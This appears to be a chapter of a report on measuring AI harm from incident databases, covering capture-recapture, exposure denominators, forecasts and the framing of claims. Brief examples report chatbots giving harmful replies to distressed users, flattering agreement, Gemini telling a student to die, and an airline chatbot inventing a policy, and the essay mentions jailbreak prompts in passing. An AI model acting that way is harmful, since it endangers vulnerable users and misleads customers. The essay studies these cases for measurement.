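The assumption that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT looks like the weakest one, but the harmful share still falls without it. Suppose a third of the conversations in 2025 took place on other chatbots, which failed 60% of the time in 2024 and never improved. The overall harmful share for 2025 would be 42%, still well below 60%. Even if those chatbots had failed every time, it would be 55%. But an average can hide a worse trend for some users. Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters and tend to agree with the user, grew from 28 to 45 million monthly users worldwide. It is popular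 with teenagers, who feature in most of the best-known cases.

Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in each estimate of harm and 1.5 in each estimate of exposure, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.7. Harm per exposure fell by more than 5% in roughly 82% of simulated cases. The paper reports a lower figure for this outcome, 59%, because its method moves weight to "unclassifiable" whenever the simulated cases disagree about the direction. It is therefore more likely than not that chatbots became safer for people in distress, provided that OpenAI graded its models fairly.

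### Better and worse denominators

Miles driven are a natural unit of exposure for self-driving cars, and companies must report the cars' crashes. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 crashes in NHTSA's register for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimated that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Crashes nearly doubled, but crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4.

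The 2025 mileage is an uncertain estimate. The researchers started from the robotaxi company Waymo's published totals and scaled them up using Waymo's share of the industry. They had two figures for this share, 49% of miles and 68% of crash reports, and used the average. But a company's share of crashes equals its share of miles only if its cars crash as often as everyone else's, which is part of what a crash rate is meant to measure. The rate fell whichever figure is used, to about 4.4 crashes per million miles with the 49% and about 7.5 with the 68%.

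The paper doesn't adjust for NHTSA's decision in June 2025 to stop requiring reports of many minor crashes. At the 2024 rate, the cars would have had about 1,760 reportable crashes in 2025, around 740 more than companies reported. The new rule probably didn't eliminate that many reports in half a year, but it could explain part of the improvement.

Deliberate harm often has no usable denominator. Mengesha and colleagues looked at investment scams that use deepfakes. Matching AIID records had risen from 13 to 21, and complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds had risen from about 48,000 to 73,000. The relevant exposure is the number of attempts, but most attempts go uncounted because scammers don't declare them and people who ignore a fake advert rarely report it. Dividing by the number of internet users would just repeat the trend in complaints, because that number barely changes.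 The researchers declined to say whether the scams were becoming more or less successful. They abstain when the experts can't agree or when the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

### Estimating what neither database recorded

All of these corrections start from incidents that somebody recorded. Capture-recapture, the method borrowed from ecologists, tries to estimate the rest. Its formula follows from one assumption. Let N be the unknown number of incidents, of which database A holds a share of A/N. If the two databases find incidents independently, A should hold the same share of the incidents in database B. The overlap should then be B × A/N, and solving for N gives:

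**N = A × B / overlap**

With 200 incidents in A, 300 in B and 120 in both, N is 500. The databases together hold 380 different incidents, which leaves 120 in neither. If the matching software misses a quarter of the overlap and finds only 90 shared incidents, N rises to 667 and the databases appear to hold 410 different incidents. The estimated number in neither then more than doubles, from 120 to 257.

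Chance matters less with numbers of this size. If the assumptions hold, a 95% interval around the 500 runs from roughly 460 to 540.

The assumption of independence is the main difficulty, because databases compiled from the same newspapers miss the same incidents. Suppose 2,000 incidents happen and newspapers cover 500 of them. Database A includes 40% of the covered incidents and database B includes 60%, each selected independently of the other. They hold 200 and 300 incidents and share 120, so the formula gives 500. It would still give 500 if 20,000 incidents had happened and newspapers had covered only 500. The method estimates how many incidents the press covered, not how many happened.

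The size of the error depends on how strongly the databases are linked. In this example B holds 60% of the incidents in A but only 15% of all incidents, so an incident in A is four times as likely as an average one to be in B. The true total is therefore four times the estimate. An analyst who can't measure this factor can still show what the total would be for factors of 1, 2 and 4.

The bias can go the other way. If volunteers don't submit incidents that another database already has, or if two databases search in different languages, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. The sources that the AIID and AIM share probably affect the estimate more than either of these.

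Mixing easy-to-find and hard-to-find incidents also lowers the estimate, even if the databases share no sources. Suppose each database finds 80% of 200 dramatic incidents and 10% of 800 obscure ones.

| | Incidents | In A | In B | In both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic | 200 | 160 | 160 | 128 | 200 |
| Obscure | 800 | 80 | 80 | 8 | 800 |
| Pooled | 1,000 | 240 | 240 | 136 | 424 |

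Estimating the two groups separately gives the correct total of 1,000, while pooling them gives 424. However, the estimate for the obscure incidents depends on eight overlapping incidents, and failing to match two of them would raise it from 800 to 1,067.

*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) applies a more elaborate version of the method to deaths at sea. It divides incidents by period or region, notes which of several reporting systems recorded each one, and estimates the number of deaths separately from the number of incidents. The number of people harmed by AI also needs a separate estimate, because unrecorded incidents may each harm fewer people than those that make the news, or far more if each person is harmed only slightly.

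With three or more databases, an analyst can check whether two of them overlap more than expected among the incidents in the third. This can show that the two share sources the third doesn't use. It can't detect a kind of incident that all three miss, because the check uses only recorded incidents. Researchers can measure how much such gaps distort an estimate only when they know the true total. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), which applies capture-recapture to incomplete logs of what AI agents did, uses only synthetic data, so the true total is known, as it isn't for real incidents.

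To estimate a trend, the analyst repeats the estimate for each year. Suppose A grows from 200 incidents to 300, B from 300 to 450 and the overlap from 120 to 270. The number of different incidents in the two databases rises by 26%, from 380 to 480, but the estimated total is 500 in both years. This suggests that the databases got better at finding incidents while the actual number of incidents stayed the same. That conclusion would be wrong if the overlap had grown because both databases had started to rely on the same few news sites.

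An analyst who uses capture-recapture in this way shouldn't also divide by an attention factor. Extra attention brings more incidents into both databases and increases their overlap, so the formula already corrects for some of it. Dividing by an attention factor would correct for that part twice.

The self-harm case shows how much the method can undercount. For 2025 the AIID had six records about individuals and AIM had three cases. The estimated total is six if all three cases were also in the AIID, and 18 if only one was. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that there were 4 million harmful conversations that year, most of which probably led to nothing a newspaper could report.

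## Using incident counts in forecasts and risk claims

A forecast based on incident counts can estimate one of three quantities: the number of records a database will add, the number of incidents that will happen, or the risk each time someone uses an AI system. Past records are enough to forecast future records if the trend continues, but forecasting incidents or the risk per use requires more than past records.

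| To forecast | What must also stay constant, or have its own forecast |
|---|---|
| Future records | Nothing else, if the trend in records continues |
| Future incidents | Reporting probability and records per reported event |
| Future risk per use | Both of those, and exposure |

Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that a database will add 600 records next year, up from 300 this year. This implies that incidents will double only if the database catches the same share of them and splits single events into several records as often as before. Even if incidents do double, the number of incidents per use will fall by a third if people use the systems three times as much.

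The AIID's recent growth shows that a forecast of records can quickly diverge from the number of incidents. Atherton counted 109 new records from February to April 2026, and editors added another 148 from May to July, a rise of 36%. Some of the second batch came from working through older reporting, including a concentrated collection from Kosovo (AI Incident Database, 2026). If additions kept growing by 36% a quarter for two years, the AIID would be adding about 1,700 records every three months, roughly as many as it had collected in total by September 2026. But the 36% reflects the work of a few editors that summer, and their working hours limit future growth in records however much harm occurs.

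### The projection of 2,500 incidents a month

Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, projected how many incidents and hazards AIM would record each month until 2030. They expected reports about AI to outgrow what supervisory authorities could handle, and wanted to compare ways of prioritizing the reports.

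Their data ran from January 2018 to October 2024. AIM recorded about 20 incidents and hazards a month in 2018, more than 500 by late 2023, and 844 in the peak month in early 2024. To extend the series, the researchers used exponential smoothing, which forecasts from a weighted average of past values and gives older months less weight. In its simplest form:

**new level = α × latest count + (1 − α) × previous level**

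With α at 0.3, a previous level of 500 and a latest count of 700, the new level is 560. This version forecasts 560 for every future month. Other versions also estimate a trend and extend it.

| Scenario | The researchers' description | Monthly count by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Unchecked adoption of AI | Over 2,500 |
| Average case | Regulation slows growth | Around 1,000 |
| Best case | Strong oversight, with a decline after 2025 | Possibly below the 2024 level |

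Exponential smoothing uses only past counts, with no input for laws or inspections, so the link between each curve and a level of regulation is an assumption. Cebrian and colleagues support it with a second projection, of "jailbreak" prompts that people shared online to get around chatbots' safeguards. The number of prompts fell after OpenAI updated ChatGPT in June 2023, and the researchers compare this fall with a curve that keeps rising. The update may well have reduced jailbreaking, but people could also have moved to private groups. Either way, one company's change to its own product is weak evidence of how a law would affect deepfake scams and car crashes.

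The worst case isn't an upper limit either, since extending past growth would have given a far higher number. The monthly count grew by roughly 80% a year from 2018 to late 2023, while going from 500 to 2,500 by 2030 takes only about 30% a year. Cebrian and colleagues also project that incidents involving robustness and digital security alone could exceed 1,000 a month by 2030. The average case has 1,000 a month for all kinds of incident combined, so this projection is consistent only with a total close to the worst case.

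With two years of newer data, we should be able to see which scenario is closest. The OECD put AIM's combined total of incidents and hazards at about 13,664 in late February 2026 and about 19,660 on 5 December. That is an increase of around 650 a month, which is higher than in late 2023 but lower than in the peak month of early 2024. On the face of it, AIM is nowhere near the worst case.

However, the projection's data end one month before AIM changed its method, so 650 new-method records and 844 old-method records aren't directly comparable. A rough conversion is possible if both methods have a count for the same period. Ground News' *AI Content 'Incidents' Skyrocket* summarises a Statista chart of AIM data, published after the change, that shows just over 200 incidents a month in early 2024. The old series had between 500 and 844 around that time. If one new-method record corresponds to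 2.5 to 4.2 old ones, the 435 incidents that Stanford HAI reported for January 2026 would be about 1,100 to 1,800 on the old scale, and AIM would have passed the projection's average case for 2030 four years early.

This conversion is shaky because the chart refers to "content incidents", which may be narrower than everything AIM collects, and the summary is third-hand. It does show, though, that the choice of conversion matters more than anything that has happened since 2024. Nobody can score the projection until the OECD settles the matter, which it could do by running its old program on a few recent months of news and comparing the results.

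Even the growth since February is hard to interpret. AIM held 14,530 incidents and hazards in May, so it added fewer than 900 in the first two or three months and over 5,000 in the next six or seven. The monthly rate roughly doubled, which could reflect more harm, more news coverage, or changes the OECD made to older records.

The number of reports is the right thing to forecast when planning an authority's workload, because staff have to read duplicates and false alarms too. But an authority wouldn't receive AIM's clusters of news articles. Under the EU AI Act, the reports would come from companies rather than newspapers. Cebrian and colleagues also point out that their figures are global and need adapting to each authority's jurisdiction. Their simulation of an authority assumes an average of 42 reports a month (25 from the general public, 12 from organised testing events and five from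 experts) instead of using the projection.

The simulation suggests that if an authority gives priority to the most serious risks, it will act mostly on experts' reports, and members of the public may stop sending theirs. Public reports would then fall even though the underlying problems continued. The reporting probability can therefore depend on what the authority did with last year's reports, so a forecast that treats it as constant will be wrong.

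### Three deepfake forecasts from one series

Abraham and colleagues forecast deepfake incidents in the AIID for the twelve months after September 2025. They fitted three models to monthly counts that were corrected for late entries but not adjusted for media attention or exposure, so the forecasts are of recorded incidents.

| Model | Incidents a month | 95% interval | Compared with the latest eight months (13.2) |
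|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 8.8 | 5 to 12 | −33% |
| Prophet | 16.4 | 12 to 21 | +24% |
| Gaussian process | 2.6 | 0 to 6 | −80% |

The models disagree because each has its own built-in rule for what happens after the data end.

ARIMA works with the changes from one month to the next. The version that Abraham and colleagues chose predicts the next change from the previous change and the previous forecast error. The influence of both fades within a few months, after which the forecast is a flat line. They chose this version because it had the best score of the eight they compared, 500.65 against 502.46 for the second best (lower is better). All eight were versions of ARIMA, so the score is not evidence that a flat line is the right kind of forecast.

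Prophet, a forecasting program, fits a trend made of straight segments and extends the last one. The researchers made the trend flexible enough to follow the steep rise of late 2023. Extending that rise makes sense if it was the start of a long expansion, but if it was a single jump after new tools came out, Prophet will predict further growth after the growth has stopped.

A Gaussian process assumes that months close together have similar counts. Far from the data, its forecasts drift back towards an average the analyst set in advance. The AIID had 296 deepfake incidents over 103 months, or 2.9 a month, very close to the forecast of 2.6. That average includes five years in which deepfakes hardly appeared in the database. The paper's table describes this forecast as "Peak passed; gradual decline", but the model would probably have forecast a decline after any surge. Abraham and colleagues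 caution that this drift towards the average makes the model unreliable for long-range forecasts.

The researchers offer the average of the three forecasts, 9.3, as a central figure for planning. But it lies outside the 95% intervals of both Prophet and the Gaussian process, and those two intervals don't overlap. If either of those models is right, 9.3 is wrong, and if ARIMA is right, its own forecast of 8.8 is better. An equal average also treats the three models as equally reliable, which is hard to defend when one of them mostly returns the long-run mean.

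The paper understates the disagreement in one place. It gives the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts as 46.7% of the highest, but the gap between 2.6 and 16.4 is 84% of the highest. The 46.7% figure is close to the gap between Prophet and ARIMA alone. Elsewhere the researchers say the range reflects large uncertainty, and they recommend planning for several scenarios. For someone staffing a fraud team, that means preparing for about 30 to 200 recorded incidents a year.

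A better way to choose between the models is to hide the latest year of data, fit each model to the rest and see which best predicts the hidden year. The test can also show how inaccurate all of them might be. From January 2023 to January 2025, the AIID averaged 6.7 deepfake incidents a month. Over the next eight months the average was 13.2, about twice what a forecast based on the earlier average would have predicted.

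The forecast period ended in September 2026, so the forecasts can now be checked against a new count of incidents. That count would have to use the same classification tool as the original series and allow for incidents that editors haven't entered yet. The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans to reclassify the AIID with a new model. If it does so before the count, the deepfake category may no longer contain the same incidents.

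### An incident index for insurers

Insurers want to know whether AI is getting safer per unit of use, much as car insurers look at deaths per mile. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which works on insurance for AI agents, tries to answer this with two indexes for 2023 to 2025.

The incident index is the average of four series:

- AIID incidents that involve generative or frontier AI
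- OpenAI's figures on content that others flagged, content it acted on unprompted, and reports it made to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children
- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and its reports to the same centre
- lawsuits about generative or frontier AI, of which 173 date from 2023 to 2025

The usage index combines users of Google's Gemini, users of ChatGPT, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that AI models process, and business spending on access to the models. Business spending counts twice, to balance the consumer figures. The analysts divided each series by its 2023 value before averaging, so both indexes start at 1.

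By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. Incidents per unit of use had therefore fallen to 3.77 / 19.26, or about 20% of the 2023 level. The analysts repeated the calculation leaving out one or two of the series at a time, and the ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions.

The individual series grew at very different speeds.

| Series | Growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AIID incidents | about × 2 | 2023–2025 |
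| Lawsuits | about × 3 | 2023–2025 |
| Business spending on AI models | × 25 | 2023–2025 |
| OpenAI's moderation figures | × 5.1 | 2024–2025 |
| Daily messages to ChatGPT | × 5.8 | 2024–2025 |

The two slowest-growing series are limited by how fast people can work, because an editor has to read and enter each incident and a lawyer has to prepare each lawsuit. Nothing similar limits the number of chatbot messages. If the AIID had 100 relevant records for 2023, it would have needed 1,900 for 2025 to keep pace with a 19-fold rise in usage, more than the entire database held in September 2026. The ratio of AIID records to usage would have fallen steeply even if the risk per use had stayed the same.

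OpenAI's moderation figures come from systems that can grow along with the product. They are also the only incident series that the analysts could compare with usage at the same company. The ratio of incidents to usage fell by only 12.5% in a year, while the main index fell by an average of 56% a year. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that OpenAI was also getting better at detecting violations, in which case harm per message may have fallen by more than 12.5%. That is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown.

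The ratio rose in only one of the 45 versions, which leaves out both the AIID and the lawsuits and puts the incident index at 145.8. The analysts rightly treat this number as an artefact of missing data. Anthropic made no reports to the centre in 2023 and has no figures for banned accounts that year, so its series has no usable starting value. But this means that the fall in the ratio rests largely on the AIID and the lawsuits. The other 44 versions all include at least one of them, so their agreement is weak evidence of whether those two series keep up with harm.

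The analysts argue that some of the biases make the result cautious. Company figures include blocked attempts, and several users may flag the same content. The analysts say both inflate the incident index, so the true fall in incidents per use should be larger than the measured one. This reasoning would hold for a simple count, but an index measures growth, so overcounting by a constant proportion cancels out.

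Suppose a company's figures include 100 harms and 100 blocked attempts in 2023, and there are 300 harms in 2025.

| Blocked attempts in 2025 | Total in 2025 | Growth in total | Growth in harm | Measured fall in incidents per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 600 | × 3 | × 3 | About right |
| 900 | 1,200 | × 6 | × 3 | Too small |
| 100 | 400 | × 2 | × 3 | Too large |

The result is cautious only in the second row, where blocked attempts grow faster than harm. This may have happened, since companies have been investing in detection, but the presence of blocked attempts doesn't by itself make the result cautious. Likewise, duplicates affect the result only if they have become more or less common.

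The growing underreporting that the analysts suspect in the AIID would have the opposite effect, making the index exaggerate the improvement. To account for all of the improvement in the AIID series, the probability that an incident is reported would have to have fallen to about a ninth of its 2023 level. That is a large drop, but it is conceivable for incidents such as invented legal citations, which were once a novelty and are now routine.

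*Underwriting the Agent Economy* draws only the safe conclusion that usage is growing much faster than recorded incidents, and says that the data can't support strong conclusions. Lowering a premium by 80% on this evidence would be reckless, especially as the paper also reports signs that the worst cases are becoming more expensive, from an airline's chatbot inventing a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths by 2025. A fivefold rise in the average loss per incident would cancel an 80% fall in incidents per use.

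### Using incidents to test company disclosures

Some questions about AI harm can be answered without knowing how often it happens. Allmendinger and colleagues used incidents to test whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their systems go on to cause. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The researchers sorted the incidents and the companies' warnings into the same 24 types of risk. For each of 1,901 incidents, they checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident and whether it disclosed it in its next filing.

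| | Disclosed before | Not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed afterwards | 845 | 99 |
| Not disclosed afterwards | 7 | 950 |

In half of the cases, the company did not disclose the risk before or after the incident. Companies disclosed the risk, before or after, for 67% of incidents in which a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but for only 2% of harms to society such as disinformation. Alphabet, for example, had warned about the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not about the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

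Chance can't easily explain the gap. When the researchers randomly reassigned the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year, companies appeared to have disclosed 29% of the harms to society in advance, compared with 1% in the real data.

The study can use an incomplete record because it treats each incident as a test case. The Turkish case shows a gap in Alphabet's filings however many similar incidents occurred that year. The exact percentages are less certain. If 200 of the 845 incidents with warnings both before and after were duplicates, the share that companies never disclosed would rise from 50% to 56%. That share also depends on the matching rule, and would fall from 50% to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counted as disclosure. Five companies account for 76% of the incidents, so the results provide little evidence about smaller ones.

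In the study, the share of incidents with no disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026 because incidents with a disclosed risk became much more numerous. The number with no disclosure stayed between about 25 and 35 a quarter, so the falling share doesn't show that companies closed most of the gap. Companies did add warnings in this period, but the share also depends on which incidents journalists covered.

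### Writing a question that resolves on a count

Forecasters often work with questions that have a definite answer on a set date, but the answer to "Will there be more than 250 AI incidents in 2024?" can depend on when someone counts them. If the question had used the AIID, the answer would have been no based on the 233 incidents that Stanford HAI reported and yes based on the 265 that The National found in July 2025, though both counts were correct at the time.

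A question avoids this if its author makes these choices in advance:

1. Name the database and the type of record. For AIM, say whether hazards count.
2. Choose the date field: the date of the incident, of the news report or of the record's creation.
3. Set the period and, separately, the date of the snapshot. The gap between them decides how many late entries count.
4. Say whether variants count. In the AIID, the simplest rule is to count incident numbers and ignore variants.
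5. Count merged and withdrawn records as they stand in the snapshot. A retired number that redirects to another record shouldn't count.
6. For a category such as deepfakes, name the taxonomy, its version and whoever assigned the labels.
7. Decide what happens if the database changes its rules, misses the snapshot date or closes.

A hypothetical example shows how much these choices can matter. Editors create 400 records during 2027, 330 for incidents dated 2027 and 70 for older ones. By July 2028 they have added 60 more incidents dated 2027, removed 15 through merges and withdrawn 5. They have also listed 25 variants.

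| Rule | Count | More than 380? |
|---|---|---|
| Records created in 2027 | 400 | Yes |
| Incidents dated 2027, snapshot of 31 December 2027 | 330 | No |
| Incidents dated 2027, snapshot of 1 July 2028 | 370 | No |
| The same, with variants | 395 | Yes |

A usable question could be "How many active incident numbers dated from 1 January to 31 December 2027 will appear in the first public AIID snapshot made on or after 1 July 2028? Issues, variants and redirected numbers don't count. Records created after 2027 count if they are in the snapshot. If no snapshot appears by 31 December 2028, the question is void."

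Atherton and McGregor tell editors to check the live site before they change anything, because a snapshot may be out of date. For a forecasting question, a fixed snapshot is an advantage because anyone can repeat the count later. The person who resolves the question should save the snapshot and publish the exact search.

Changes to the database's rules need the most thought. Resolving the question on whatever the database contains is simple, but makes it partly a forecast of editorial policy. Cancelling the question after any rule change avoids that problem, but databases revise their rules so often that many questions would never resolve. A reasonable compromise is to cancel only if the database's maintainers announce a new definition of an incident or replace the software that classifies its articles. AIM's change in November 2024 would have met that test, but the AIID's new guide of October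 2026 would not, because it kept the definition and mostly clarified how to apply it.

People who bet on incident counts could also manipulate them, because anyone can submit articles to the AIID. Someone who has bet on a high count could submit forgotten stories, which might all be real incidents that belong in the database. Questions with large sums at stake should therefore use a source that bettors can't add to.

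### Four common claims

Booth reports in TIME that AI incidents rose 50% "year-over-year from 2022 to 2024". This could mean 50% over the whole period or 50% in each of two years, which would make 125% in total. The AI Index's figures are clearer. According to the security blog RockCyber, the Index's 2025 edition gave a count of 233 incidents for 2024, 56.4% more than for 2023.

The 362 for 2025 comes from the next edition, so Stanford HAI may have taken both counts at about the same point in the following year. If so, both counts would be missing a similar share of late entries, and the 55% rise would be a fairer comparison than the 37% based on the later count for 2024, though it would still be a rise in records. A claim the data can support is: "The number of incidents that the AIID listed for the previous year rose 55% between the 2025 and 2026 editions of the AI Index. Some of the increase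 reflects greater media attention."

**"Company X has the most incidents."** Alphabet has the most incidents and OpenAI the second most in the data Allmendinger and colleagues pooled from three databases. Both companies have enormous numbers of users, and Alphabet's products range from a search engine to robotaxis. Atherton and McGregor warn that a high count may also result from how editors have used tags in the past.

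The ranking also leaves out many incidents whose developer is unknown. Booth reports that the developer is unknown in more than a third of incidents since 2023. When a scam spreads on Facebook, journalists can name Meta, but they often can't find out which company's tool produced the fake video. Suppose that of 250 incidents, 100 involve company A's systems, 60 involve company B's and 90 have an unknown developer. If B made the tools in half of the unknown cases and A made none, B's real total is 105 and it overtakes A.

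The claim is defensible in this form: "Of the incidents since 2016 that three public databases had recorded by September 2026, researchers linked more to Alphabet than to any other company. This doesn't account for how many people use its products." Claiming that Alphabet's products are more dangerous would require knowing how many times each product was used.

**"This harm is declining."** Booth reports that AI-generated misinformation and discrimination decreased in 2025, based on AIID records classified by a language model. The article's figures for all incidents ran only to October. If the analysts compared ten months of 2025 with all of 2024, an unchanged rate would look like a 17% fall, before allowing for late entries.

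Journalists also lose interest in these two harms more easily than in most others. Simon Mylius, who helped build the classification tool, told TIME that misinformation and the erosion of rights are less obvious in any single incident but add up to significant harm.

Such data support at most the claim that the AIID had fewer records of AI discrimination for 2025 than for 2024 at the time of the count. To show that discrimination itself had declined, someone would need a source that doesn't depend on news value, such as annual audits that send matched applications to the same hiring systems.

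**"At least N people were harmed."** Incident databases are better suited to this claim than to the other three, because a minimum stays true even if some incidents were never recorded. It can still be false if the count includes the same person twice or people who haven't been shown to be harmed.

Suppose an analyst adds up the people mentioned in these records.

| Record | People mentioned | People documented as injured or defrauded |
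|---|---|---|
| Four car crashes | 6 injured | 6 |
| Undecided lawsuit over a scheduling program | 40 workers | 0 |
| Chatbot leak | 10,000 exposed accounts | 0 |
| Investment scam | 500 victims | 500 |
| One video from the same scam | 30 of those victims | 0 |
| Total | 10,576 | 506 |

The records support the statement "At least 506 people were injured or lost money. Another 40 allege harm in an undecided lawsuit, and a leak exposed 10,000 accounts." The headline "at least 10,576 people were harmed" would be wrong because it treats an allegation as a fact, counts 30 people twice and assumes that each exposed account belonged to a different person who suffered harm. Some people reasonably count the loss of privacy as harm in itself, but writers who do so should state it in the claim.
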